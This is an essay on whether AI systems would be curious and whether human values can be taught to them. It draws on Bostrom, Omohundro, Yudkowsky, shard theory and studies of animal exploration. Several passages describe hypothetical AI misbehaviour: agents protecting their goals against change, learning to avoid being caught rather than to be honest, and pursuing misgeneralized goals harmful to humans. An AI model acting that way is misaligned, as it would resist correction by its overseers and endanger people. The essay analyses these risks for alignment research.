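One argument is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would realize that knowledge is worth having for its own sake, and that this belief would motivate it to seek knowledge. Bostrom discusses the general form of this argument, which people usually make about moral beliefs. One possible answer is David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, but Bostrom doesn't think his thesis depends on it. An intelligent agent might have a desire strong enough to override the belief, or it might plan superbly without acquiring such beliefs.

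Bostrom also mentions some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong argues for a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, on the grounds that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist physically as well as in theory. If Bostrom or Armstrong is right, an intelligent mind need not value knowledge for its own sake. Curiosity could still be common in practice, however, because the thesis concerns which minds are possible and offers little evidence about which ones developers are likely to produce with current training methods.

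Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why even the machine that calculates pi would seek information. Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom therefore expects agents to value many kinds of information. In the standard model, the value of information is never negative. But in practice, knowledge takes time and effort to acquire and space to store, and an agent with access to reliable experts may need little of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

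Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have several. They would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, avoid damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests that the system feels an urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, for example, but they wouldn't normally be described as having a drive to do it.

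Omohundro's drives do not include curiosity, although self-knowledge comes close. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, he considered a machine that can rewrite its own software. A small mistake could change its goals and so ruin its whole future, judged by its current goals. The machine would therefore want to understand itself in detail before changing anything. A chess robot of this kind would study its own program closely, but only for the sake of chess. If machines take over their own improvement, this argument gives a good reason to expect them to investigate themselves, but no reason to expect them to enjoy doing so.

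### Learners that cannot do the calculation

Calculating the exact value of information quickly becomes impractical as the number of unknowns grows. Suppose an agent could investigate twenty yes-or-no questions in any order. Each question is either unanswered, answered yes or answered no, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible states of knowledge. A complete plan would have to specify what to investigate next in each state. Any realistic environment contains far more than twenty unknowns, and a new learner doesn't know the probabilities or the payoffs either.

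A built-in bonus for novelty makes the calculation unnecessary. The agent that counts 5 points for learning something new tries option B once, without knowing how many rounds remain. It earns as much as the agent that worked everything out if there are ten rounds, and loses 4 points on average if there is only one. That loss is small in a life full of long problems, but the bonus has to be the right size, since an agent with a bonus of 3 would never try B. Evolution or a designer could set the size by trial and error. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory, which rewards an agent for learning progress, develops this idea, as do simulations in which indirect rewards perform best.

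Yudkowsky and Soares partly anticipate the difficulty. They point out that a mind with the general concept of value of information needn't add up every possible answer, because it can estimate how often a certain kind of discovery proves useful. But a learner must first acquire the experience and reasoning ability to make such estimates. One commenter on Soares's post raises this problem, arguing that a superintelligence could plan its way into curious behaviour, but that a curiosity drive is a very effective way to become superintelligent in the first place because it lets a learner improve through free play.

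Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher particularly interested in how the brain learns, also thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential to capability in the early stages of reinforcement learning. In a forum discussion, he says he expects programmers to write one into the reward function when they find they need it. But he thinks it is bad for alignment, the effort to make an AI want what people intend it to want. For example, a curious AI might be torn between rescuing someone from a burning house and watching what a person does when on fire.

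Byrnes suggests that developers might be able to switch off the curiosity drive once the AI is intelligent enough, with no loss of capability. The AI could then seek information to serve its other goals. People already do this when they read a very boring book because they need something in it, even though they are more curious about almost anything else.

Another commenter on Soares's post doubts that even young learners always need curiosity. The commenter argues that curiosity develops only when the world is unpredictable enough to contain something worth learning, but not so unpredictable that learning is hopeless. The learner must also be able to remember and use what it discovers, and live long enough for the learning to be worthwhile. Plants can't act on discoveries, so on this view they are never curious.

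Machines can avoid some of the constraints that make curiosity useful to animals. A kitten has to play in order to learn to hunt, because it can't inherit the contents of an adult cat's brain. The manufacturer of a robot cat could copy a fully trained network into every new body. A fleet of robots could also explore without any of them being curious. Each would stick to its own assumption about the world until it succeeded or broke down, and the shared network would learn from the results. The commenter adds that people have already explored a great deal and recorded it, so a network trained on those records may need to explore less for itself.

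The case for a built-in drive is therefore strongest for a single learner that starts from nothing and rarely gets a reward. It is much weaker for a language model, which starts reinforcement learning with a large store of human knowledge and can improve, as R1-Zero did, by sampling different answers and having a computer check them.

### Whether a mind would keep its curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI that began with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with something more efficient, because its resources are limited and any it wastes on useless puzzles can't go toward its other goals. They think a superintelligence would most likely investigate things only when it calculates that doing so would serve those goals, but they say this isn't guaranteed.

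The prediction depends on whether the AI values discovery or only uses it. Suppose an AI spends a tenth of its resources on puzzles that teach it nothing useful. If it cares only about making titanium cubes, dropping the puzzles would free those resources for cubes. If it also values solving puzzles, it will count solving fewer of them as a loss. It would then keep the puzzles for the same reason that the cube maker wouldn't adopt happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they limit the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that don't prefer to seek information "in an emotional way".

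Omohundro's argument that AIs will protect their goals supports the same conclusion. An agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has, so it will usually reject the change. He and Bostrom both describe exceptions. An agent might delete part of its goals to save storage space if it never expects that part to matter, or adopt a new goal to make a commitment that others can trust. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals to please others who care what they are. An AI might conceivably give up its curiosity for that reason, if people were unwilling to work with a machine that wanted to experiment on them.

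People are the only minds known to have reflected on where their drives came from, and they have mostly kept them. A commenter on Soares's post says he understands why evolution made him want to live, but wouldn't be content to die even if he had a million offspring. This is limited evidence, because people can't delete a drive even if they want to. But it illustrates that a mind can keep a value after learning that it began as a means to something else.

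### Musk's plan for a curious AI

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wants to make AI curious as a safety measure. He said in July 2023 that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", as Fortune (2023) reported. He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together are probably less interesting than humanity. His plan depends on a curious AI wanting people to survive and flourish, but not on intelligence bringing curiosity, since training would supply it.

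Scott Alexander disputes this in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations instead of keeping the rest. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that wanted fascinating minds to study could almost certainly build more fascinating ones than ours.

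Musk defended the idea in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Dwarkesh Patel asked why an AI would not find robots more interesting than people. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would only slightly increase the number of identical robots and would destroy all the information associated with humanity. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He argues that an AI that maximized interest would compare people with everything else it could make from the same resources, so it is not enough for people to be more interesting than rocks.

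Musk told Patel that these were probabilities, not certainties, and that trying was better than not trying. He does not expect people to stay in control. In October 2026 he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that a superintelligence would treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, according to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the interview.

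Alexander also doubts that training would produce the intended kind of curiosity. His objection resembles the problem with the maze agents, whose reward fitted "go to yellow things" as well as "go to lines". Suppose developers reward an AI for everything it does that looks curious, such as uncovering lost Mayan cities in Guatemala or sending probes to the moons of Neptune. The AI may have learned the goal of knowing the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty.

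## The argument over whether human values can be taught to a mind built differently

Parents face a version of the problem Alexander raised about rewarding an AI for looking curious. They can praise a child for sharing and punish it for stealing, but they can't see which motives the child is learning. Most children still grow up with something like the values their parents hoped for. Many people have therefore proposed raising a machine the same way, with kind but occasionally strict parents, so that Turing's child machine would learn both values and skills from its teachers.

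Yudkowsky argued in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) that trying to teach human values to a mind built differently would fail. The name comes from a science fiction show in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can fly through asteroids. Their captain pries off the lever that controls this ability and takes it to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would be useless without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake because the lever is visible and moves, while the machinery is hidden and always there. Similarly, parents can see that children turn out differently when people treat them differently, but they never see how the same treatment affects a child without a human brain, so they can easily credit everything to upbringing.

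### What upbringing acts on

Some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather. They need more inborn structure than animals whose fur is always thick, even though their environment seems to have more influence on their coats. Both kinds need inborn instructions for growing thick fur, but those that respond to cold also need a way to sense temperature and a connection between the sensor and the fur.

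People tend to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred. Yudkowsky attributes this to natural selection, because our ancestors gained by cooperating with those who cooperated. He thinks loving parents activate this response in a child, but a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would lack the response and would keep that goal even after a loving childhood. He concludes that it would be easier to program a machine to be kind unconditionally than to program it to become kind if its parents were.

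His evidence is uneven. He points out that nobody can raise a fish as a Mormon or send a lizard to college, which shows that what is learned depends on the learner. He also cites creole languages, which arise when children who hear a makeshift mixture of languages develop a full grammar that the adults around them lacked. Those children clearly add something to what they hear, though a general preference for regular patterns might explain this as well as an inborn grammar would. His weakest example is the Soviet Union's failure to raise selfless citizens, which could have had many causes besides human nature.

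As the fur example shows, a conditional response is more complex than a fixed one when each needs its own mechanism. But a single general mechanism can replace many fixed responses. A program that can multiply any two numbers is much shorter than a table of all the products. A learning algorithm can also be short, even though it makes a learner's behaviour depend on almost everything the learner meets. So upbringing requires machinery in the learner, but that machinery might be simple and might have little to do with values.

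At the time, Yudkowsky also expected programmers to write an AI's responses line by line, and he asked whether they would really write the code for a sullen teenager. Language models have since learned plausible replies to kindness and insults from human text, without anyone programming those replies. Experiments, including tests of what researchers call the persona selection model, are needed to determine whether such replies reflect the model's own motives or only those of a persona.

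### Why children learn more than how to avoid punishment

Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed the comparison with children in a chatroom conversation and later published the transcript. Alexander began with an account from psychology in which parents punish a child for stealing, and the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". A few people, such as sociopaths, learn only the second rule. Most acquire a real aversion to stealing, which at least some of them would keep even if they had absolute power. Alexander asked why an AI would not acquire the same aversion.

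Yudkowsky replied that children are born with a kind of parts list, and a good upbringing leads them to assemble a conscience from it. Even some children in bad circumstances develop sympathy, because it comes easily to humans. He suggested that one part might have evolved from the way human ancestors already predicted other people, by imagining themselves in their place. If they also felt some of what they imagined, they would wince when somebody else dropped a rock on their own foot, and they would have a good idea of which favours others would appreciate. That would have taken only a small addition to a brain that already predicted people this way. A machine that predicts people by some other method might lack the mechanism this addition builds on.

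Alexander offered an explanation that needs no special parts. A five-year-old might consider two rules, "never steal" and "steal only when nobody is looking", and try the second by taking a cookie. Five-year-olds are bad at this, so the child gets caught, settles on "never steal", and doesn't try the other rule again after growing clever enough to get away with it. If this is right, developers might instil honesty in an AI by starting while it is still too weak to deceive them.

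Yudkowsky thought experimental psychology had ruled this out, citing the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Most people do badly when the rule connects even numbers with red backs, but much better when it says that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. The conventional explanation is that people have an inborn ability to detect cheats. But people also already know what a drinking age is for, so common sense leads them to the right cards. Language models, which did not evolve to catch cheats, also reason better about familiar rules. This evidence barely weakens Alexander's story, because an ability to detect cheats wouldn't explain why a child stops wanting to steal.

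Alexander then asked whether an engineer could build a network with the same inborn settings as a human brain, give it the same experience, and get the same result. Yudkowsky thought obviously not. Developers train an AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights of a large network to reduce a measure of error. Evolution instead made random changes to a compact set of instructions for wiring a brain. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, or 750 megabytes of information. Yudkowsky assumed that a tenth of this does anything and that a tenth of that concerns the brain, leaving about 7.5 megabytes. The brain built from those instructions has some 100 trillion connections and learns vastly more during life.

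Alexander concluded that he had been confusing evolution with childhood. These are separate processes in humans, while AI training combines them. That is a good reason not to expect current training to reproduce a human child by accident. But Alexander had asked about copying what evolution produced, which wouldn't require rerunning evolution. If engineers knew what those 7.5 megabytes contained, they could in principle write it into a learner's architecture, learning rules and reward function. In practice, nobody knows what they contain, and Yudkowsky said that neuroscience can't yet explain how genes give rise to empathy.

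### Inborn rewards and learned values

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Steven Byrnes defends two claims that many people think contradict each other. The first is that genes predict a good deal of a person's personality, while ordinary differences in parenting have little lasting effect. The second is that people develop their beliefs, goals and preferences during life through reinforcement learning, starting with no knowledge of the world or of what is valuable in it. The claims seem to conflict because, if children learn their values from rewards, parents might be able to decide those values by handing out the rewards.

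Byrnes answers that a child's rewards arise inside its own head, as Singh and colleagues noted of animals, so the child may find praise pleasant, neutral or even unpleasant. A child who enjoys thinking defiant thoughts may get that reward 3,000 times a day, each time at exactly the moment of the thought. The parents can offer praise a few times a day, and because they can't see the child's thoughts, they will sometimes praise a child who has misbehaved without their noticing.

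Byrnes also thinks people keep learning after childhood. Adults try out new places, jobs and friends, and gradually settle into whatever suits their own reward functions, so the effects of parenting fade. As evidence, he mentions that many people behave differently with their families and with their friends, and that most Americans changed their minds about gay marriage as adults. There are exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias. If he is right, a five-year-old who learned not to steal by getting caught would be unlikely to keep that rule as an adult unless something in the adult's reward function supported it.

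Heritability studies aren't enough to support the whole argument. They compare people who had fairly ordinary upbringings, so they don't show what all humans have in common or what a very unusual upbringing would do. A heritable trait also doesn't have to be directly inborn. A commenter on Byrnes's post gives the example of someone born small and weak, who may learn to be fearful because aggressive people are more dangerous to them.

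An AI developer has one advantage over a parent because the developer writes the reward function. But a developer who scores only the AI's behavior can't tell a good motive from a convenient one any better than a parent can. A machine with loving parents but the wrong reward function would learn from them mainly how to get whatever it found rewarding. For example, encouraging its questions would not make it curious the way a child is if the child's brain rewards discovery and the machine's reward function doesn't.

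### What the genome can specify

Byrnes's inborn rewards have to connect somehow with the complicated things people care about. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that genes can't make most of those connections directly.

Turner starts with an engineering problem. Suppose developers want an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn what a tree is, but before training nobody knows which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. So the developers can't write code in advance that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it. The genome has the same problem with the brain. It can't specify a circuit that fires whenever someone thinks about death, their family or cheating on their partner, because those concepts form during life in places nobody could predict. But it can specify a circuit connected to the senses,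 since the nerve cells leading from the eye are in a predictable place. He thinks a crude detector for cute faces, wired to produce reward, would be entirely possible.

Turner points out that the brains of people blind from birth are organized quite differently. This counts against the suggestion that a circuit could detect everyone's concept of a person in roughly the same part of the brain. If caring about others depended on such a circuit, people blind from birth would lose whatever it contributed.

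Commenters on Turner's essay describe two indirect routes. One notes that organisms without brains already seek food and avoid danger, so evolution had built signals for bodily states such as hunger long before it built complex brains. Genes could connect a new brain to those signals, and learning could then associate hunger with particular foods. Turner accepted much of this but didn't see how it would make love for one's family easier to explain. Another commenter suggests that a simple inborn detector can pick out the right concept early in life, after which the learned concept can take over. Newly hatched goslings, for example, follow the first large moving thing they see, which is usually their mother, and soon learn to recognize her in particular. The method fails when the first moving thing is a person. These routes weaken Turner's conclusion for concepts that have a reliable early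 cue, but they leave most of the detail to learning.

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, developed this picture into shard theory. A shard is an influence on decisions, created by past rewards and activated by certain situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who is rewarded by seeing a friend smile. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke, so similar thoughts come more readily in similar situations. After many such episodes, the person has a friendship shard that favours plans involving friends, although the genome needed to supply only a reward for something as simple as a smile. On this theory, a person's values are a large collection of such influences, which may conflict.

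If values form this way, the inborn part could be quite small. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the brain's reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. *The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise shard theory. Political attitudes, for example, are partly heritable, although no gene could contain a concept of a modern political party. Shard theory can accommodate this finding, because genes that alter what a person finds rewarding, or how quickly they learn, will indirectly alter the values they end up with. The finding is hard to reconcile with a theory in which experience alone determines values.

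*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares shard theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning. But it neglects top-down influences in the brain, which could make learned values less dependent on particular situations. For instance, someone may decide on principle to be honest, and then be honest in situations where honesty never brought any reward.

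Shard theory gives more reason than Yudkowsky's view to hope that a machine can be taught human values, because it doesn't require the machine to share millions of years of human ancestry. In a discussion of *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, Pope's collaborator explains that the two of them want to understand how values form in people and recreate the important part of that process inside an AI, rather than imitate evolution and hope that human values emerge. A critic in the same discussion worries that the process isn't precise enough, and that repeating it might produce many sets of values that lead to similar behaviour in ordinary life. If a powerful agent pursued any one of these sets to the full, the critic fears, the result would be terrible by the standards of the others.

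### A small genome with strong rules

People who argue for learning often say that the genome is too small to describe a whole mind. In *A critique of pure learning*, neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) agrees about the size but draws a very different conclusion.

He estimates that the human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little over 10¹¹. A complete list of connections would therefore need

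10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome can hold about a gigabyte, so a list of every connection in the brain would be roughly half a million times too long to fit. But the genome of a tiny worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections can determine nearly every connection.

The human genome has to supply rules instead of a list of connections, and rules can be very powerful. A rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours would wire up a grid of any size. Zador gives a more interesting example that specifies a champion Go player in one sentence: find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game.

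Animals show how much such rules can achieve. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Even where learning is essential, it often fills in an inborn framework. Young rats have cells that start to map their surroundings the first time they leave the nest, but the map depends on where they go. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, and then learn to recognize individuals.

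So the size of the genome doesn't favour either side as much as it seems to. The genome is too small to specify every connection in a brain, but a few megabytes are plenty for rules that strongly bias what an animal will notice, want and learn. Burrows and faces also fit Turner's argument better than they might appear, because the genome has fairly direct access to movement and vision, and neither example requires it to locate an abstract concept such as justice.

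### Evolution as an analogy for training

Yudkowsky's side also has an argument about training in general, based on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but few people have that as their goal, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky told Alexander that this is because early humans didn't know what led to successful reproduction. Evolution could more easily produce an animal that dislikes rotten food than one that wants descendants and knows how rotten food would affect their number. Similarly, developers may end up with an AI that, like the maze agents, pursues things that only coincided with the intended goal in training.

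A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this argument, predicts that a superintelligence's goals will bear no resemblance to what its makers trained it for. Another character, Simplicia, replies that developers constantly train systems to do very specific tasks, and the systems do them. Yudkowsky's view lies between these. When Alexander asked him about an AI that learned to play the video game Minecraft, Yudkowsky expected its plans to match the achievements it was rewarded for quite well, because training would reveal and remove any tendency that interfered with them. He expects trouble when the AI has to act in situations that differ from its training, or when nobody can write down a score for what they want.

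Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy between evolution and AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a prediction that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, much as human civilization developed very quickly by evolutionary standards, and that current alignment methods will not keep up. Pope thinks AI training is much more like human learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with him, says shard theory focuses on what human learning and AI training have in common.

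Evolution and learning form two nested loops. A brain that updates itself twice a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Evolution adjusts the genome a little and then discards nearly everything the animal learned. AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computing power into directly adjusting the network they intend to use. Pope argues that to reproduce what happened to humans, they would have to build a learner whose own reward function contained nothing they cared about, and let it learn billions of times faster than they could correct it.

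Pope also questions the usual comparison between ancient and modern humans. Each person learns from scratch in their own time, so a hunter-gatherer and an office worker are like the results of two separate training runs. The differences between them are weak evidence about how a single trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this sets too high a standard. If a comparison were worthless whenever AI lacked its exact mechanism, people would have to give up most historical comparisons. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* accepts evolution as a guide but draws the opposite conclusion from it. Human intelligence has enormously increased the human population, so by evolution's measure it has been a great success. That is true so far, but it concerns results, not motives. Humans reproduced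 successfully while wanting food, sex, status and children, and an AI could likewise produce the results its developers rewarded while wanting something else.

The dispositions we should expect a machine to inherit depend on whether its training is more like evolution or childhood. If training is like evolution, the finished weights are like a newborn's brain. They would contain whatever tendencies had raised the system's score, perhaps including a tendency to seek information, and later teaching by users would act on those tendencies. If training is like childhood, the newborn's brain corresponds to the starting weights, which are nearly random before pretraining. The machine then inherits only what its designers put into its architecture, learning rule and reward function, and it becomes like a person only to the extent that its rewards and experiences are like a person's.

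Zador thinks that training has to supply what animals get from both evolution and childhood. He notes that when developers retrain a network for a new task, they usually keep all or most of its connections, whereas animals pass on only what fits into a genome. A language model at the start of post-training is an extreme case, since pretraining may have given it far more detailed dispositions than any newborn has. Advice about raising an AI then depends heavily on when in its training the raising begins.

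### Measuring how much structure a learner needs

Argument alone can show that upbringing isn't sufficient, since the same lessons have different effects on a child, a lizard and a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. It can also show that nobody would have to program every human value separately, because people acquire most of theirs without a list. But how much inborn structure a machine would need, and of what kind, has to be measured, because estimates made by argument change too easily. Turner originally put the chance that the genome has evolved a way to detect thoughts about other people below 4%. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he gave about an 8% chance that it has access to several interesting kinds of mental event. He then went down to 3%, partly because of a 1950s critique that traced the supposedly innate pecking of chicks to movements they make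 inside the egg.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure inborn structure in artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognize handwritten digits. A much smaller network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, served as the genome. It learned to produce the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels. The researchers alternated between improving the large network and fitting the small one to it 500 times. A large network wired entirely by the small one then identified 94% of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. Even a "genome" of about 600 numbers produced 79% accuracy.

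The head start was quite specific. It slightly slowed the network down in learning to recognize clothing. With colour photographs of animals and vehicles, networks with inborn wiring started out better but improved no faster than others that had reached the same level.

In an experiment that bears more directly on values, Shuvaev and colleagues rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forward as fast as possible. Networks that started with random weights typically learned odd methods, such as tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs, which often earned about as much reward as running. Networks that started with wiring from a small "genome" ran normally. Since the reward was the same, the initial wiring influenced which rewarded behaviour a network adopted. However, the genome had itself been fitted to networks that had learned the same task, and running is much easier to score than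 kindness or curiosity.

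## What studies of animals and children show about the origins of curiosity

Animals and children inherit something comparable to the wiring that made the simulated cheetah run normally, and they also learn throughout their lives. Their curiosity could be inherited or learned. A young animal that explores will sometimes find food or warmth, so it might learn to like exploring. If all curiosity arose this way, a machine that learned from rewards might acquire it without inheriting anything.

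### Why psychologists rejected the idea that curiosity is learned

The psychologist Clark Hull's influential drive theory held that all motivation begins with needs such as hunger, thirst, sex and avoiding pain, and that anything else becomes rewarding only because it predicts that one of these needs will be met. This implied that animals learn to explore because exploring leads to food and comfort.

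In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review the observations that led most psychologists to give up this explanation of curiosity. In 1950, Harry Harlow described how rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. Other experimenters found that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar space. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Experimenters could even teach an animal something else by using the chance to explore as a reward.

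These results show that the urge to explore is strong, but not whether it is learned, since learned urges can be strong too. Two other findings are better evidence of its origin. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect it with food or comfort. Exploration also keeps its appeal even when food doesn't follow it, whereas a learned reward normally fades. If food stops following a bell, for example, an animal gradually loses interest in the bell. Exploring might still turn up good things often enough to keep a learned taste alive, but that wouldn't explain why newborns explore. Berlyne concluded that it "seemed less and less likely" that exploration derived from hunger, thirst, fear and similar drives.

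Nobody in this dispute doubted that exploring helps animals survive. They disagreed about whether each animal has to discover its benefits for itself. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built the motive in, as part of the animal's reward function. (Computer simulations in which reward functions evolve have since shown how selection could produce such a motive.)

### Breeding birds that explore quickly or slowly

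If curiosity is built in, genes should be able to strengthen or weaken it. Dutch researchers tested this by breeding great tits, a common European songbird, for fast or slow exploration over four generations. The researchers took ten-day-old nestlings from the wild, reared them by hand, and tested each bird at one to two months old (van Oers, Sepers and colleagues, 2020, *Epigenetics of Animal Personality*).

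Each bird received a score from 0 to 20. Half of the points depended on how quickly it explored a room containing five artificial trees. A bird that visited four trees within a minute scored 10, and one that hadn't reached a fourth tree after ten minutes scored 0. The other half depended on how it responded to two strange objects that the researchers put in its cage, a Pink Panther model and a small battery. Each object was worth up to 5 points, and a bird that pecked it got all 5.

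The researchers then paired high scorers with each other and low scorers with each other. To limit the influence of the parents' behaviour, they moved the eggs to nests in the wild. A day after the chicks hatched, the researchers mixed the broods so that half of a slow family grew up with half of a fast one. When the chicks were ten days old, the researchers brought them back to rear by hand. *Drd4 gene polymorphisms are associated with personality variation in a passerine bird* (Fidler, van Oers and colleagues, 2007) reports that after four generations, birds from the fast line scored 14.55 on average and birds from the slow line 0.81.

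The experiment gave a heritability of 54%. Breeders can estimate heritability with the formula

h² = R / S

Here S is how far the chosen parents differ from the average of their generation, and R is how far their offspring differ from that average. If a generation averages 8 points and the chosen parents average 12, S is 4. If their chicks average 10.16, R is 2.16 and the heritability is 2.16/4, or 54%. Chicks from both lines shared nests and foster parents, so the difference between the lines was probably mostly genetic, although moving an egg doesn't remove the effects of whatever the mother put into it.

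Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that comes from inherited genetic differences. A heritability of 54% doesn't mean that genes supply 54% of any one bird's urge to explore. Heritability also doesn't measure how far a trait is built in. Great tits have two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero, because the few birds with one leg have usually lost the other in an accident. A drive that every member of a species inherited in equal strength would also have a heritability of zero.

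Heritability also changes with circumstances, as Class, Brommer and van Oers (2019) found in *Exploratory behavior undergoes genotype–age interactions in a wild bird*. Over nearly twenty years, researchers caught wild great tits, kept them overnight, and counted their movements during two minutes in a similar room with five trees. They had scores and ages for 5,144 birds, and used family trees to separate inherited variation from the rest:

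h² = V_A / (V_A + V_R)

V_A is the variation due to inherited differences, and V_R is the variation that remains after allowing for factors such as season and observer. For birds less than a year old, V_A was 14.7 and V_R was 32.1, which gives a heritability of 0.31. For adults, V_A was 10.3 and V_R was 57.5, which gives a heritability of 0.15, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

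Part of this fall came from the increase in V_R, which would lower heritability even if the genes mattered as much as before. But a more detailed analysis by age found that the genetic influence also changed, and that the genes associated with exploring in a bird's first year were only weakly related to how it explored at two. There were fewer than a quarter as many adults as juveniles, so the adult figures are uncertain, but they give reason not to assume that an inherited tendency to explore is fixed for life.

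It is also unclear how much these tests measure curiosity. A slow bird may be as interested in the fifth tree as a fast one but more afraid of crossing an open room. A fast bird may be restless rather than curious. Four generations of selection could therefore have changed the birds' boldness or activity without much changing their desire for information.

### The search for particular genes

Fidler and colleagues compared the fast and slow lines of great tits for differences in *Drd4*, the gene for one of the brain's dopamine receptors. Several studies had linked variants of this gene to novelty-seeking in people, but others had contradicted them. At one position in the birds' gene, the DNA has either the letter C or T. The T form was less common in the slow line than in the fast one.

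That could have happened by chance, because each line descended from a small number of birds. Fidler and colleagues therefore tested 91 birds that had not been bred for exploration and came from 17 wild nests. Birds with two copies of C scored lower on average than birds with at least one T, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

However, the letter itself may have no effect, because both forms of the gene specify the same protein. The variant may only be a marker for some other difference nearby. Van Oers and colleagues later reported that researchers searching more widely for such genes had found small effects and no clear, consistent pattern. We would expect this if many genes each affect exploration slightly, perhaps through fear, activity or sensitivity to reward.

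The birds might also have passed on something besides their DNA sequence. In a process called methylation, cells attach small chemical tags to DNA, which can change how active a gene is. Early experience can alter these tags, and in some organisms, mainly plants, parents pass them on. If great tits did the same, part of the 54% might reflect the inherited effects of experience.

van Oers and colleagues compared pooled blood samples from six fast and six slow birds of the fourth generation at about 1.5 million places in the DNA. They found no place where methylation differed reliably between the lines. They also crossed the two lines and compared brothers and sisters among the second generation of descendants. In eight families, the most exploratory chick scored 15 on average and the least exploratory scored 1, but overall patterns of methylation followed family membership more than exploration.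 The samples were small, and blood is only a stand-in for brain tissue, though methylation in the two is closely correlated in this species. The result leaves ordinary genetic differences as the likeliest explanation for most of the heritability.

Researchers cannot breed people for curiosity, so they usually estimate heritability in humans by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who are less alike genetically. It is still unclear how far the earliest forms of curiosity are inborn. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) leaves for future research the question of how far infants are born with a tendency to focus on informative events.

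### How rearing and company change exploration

Animals of the same species can differ greatly in how much they explore, depending on where they live. Researchers call one such difference the captivity effect. In *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys*, Forss, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2021) offered seven groups of vervets in South Africa eight unfamiliar things, including popcorn, canned sardines, seashells, plastic cars and rubber butterflies. Two groups lived in a sanctuary, where people had hand-reared most of the monkeys. Four wild groups were used to researchers, and another ran away from people, so the researchers filmed it with hidden cameras.

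The sanctuary monkeys approached the new things most often, followed by the wild monkeys accustomed to people, and then the group that avoided people. Free time and energy can't easily explain the difference between the wild groups, because they all lived in the same reserve and faced similar demands. They are, however, a common explanation for the captivity effect, since captive animals don't have to find food or watch for predators.

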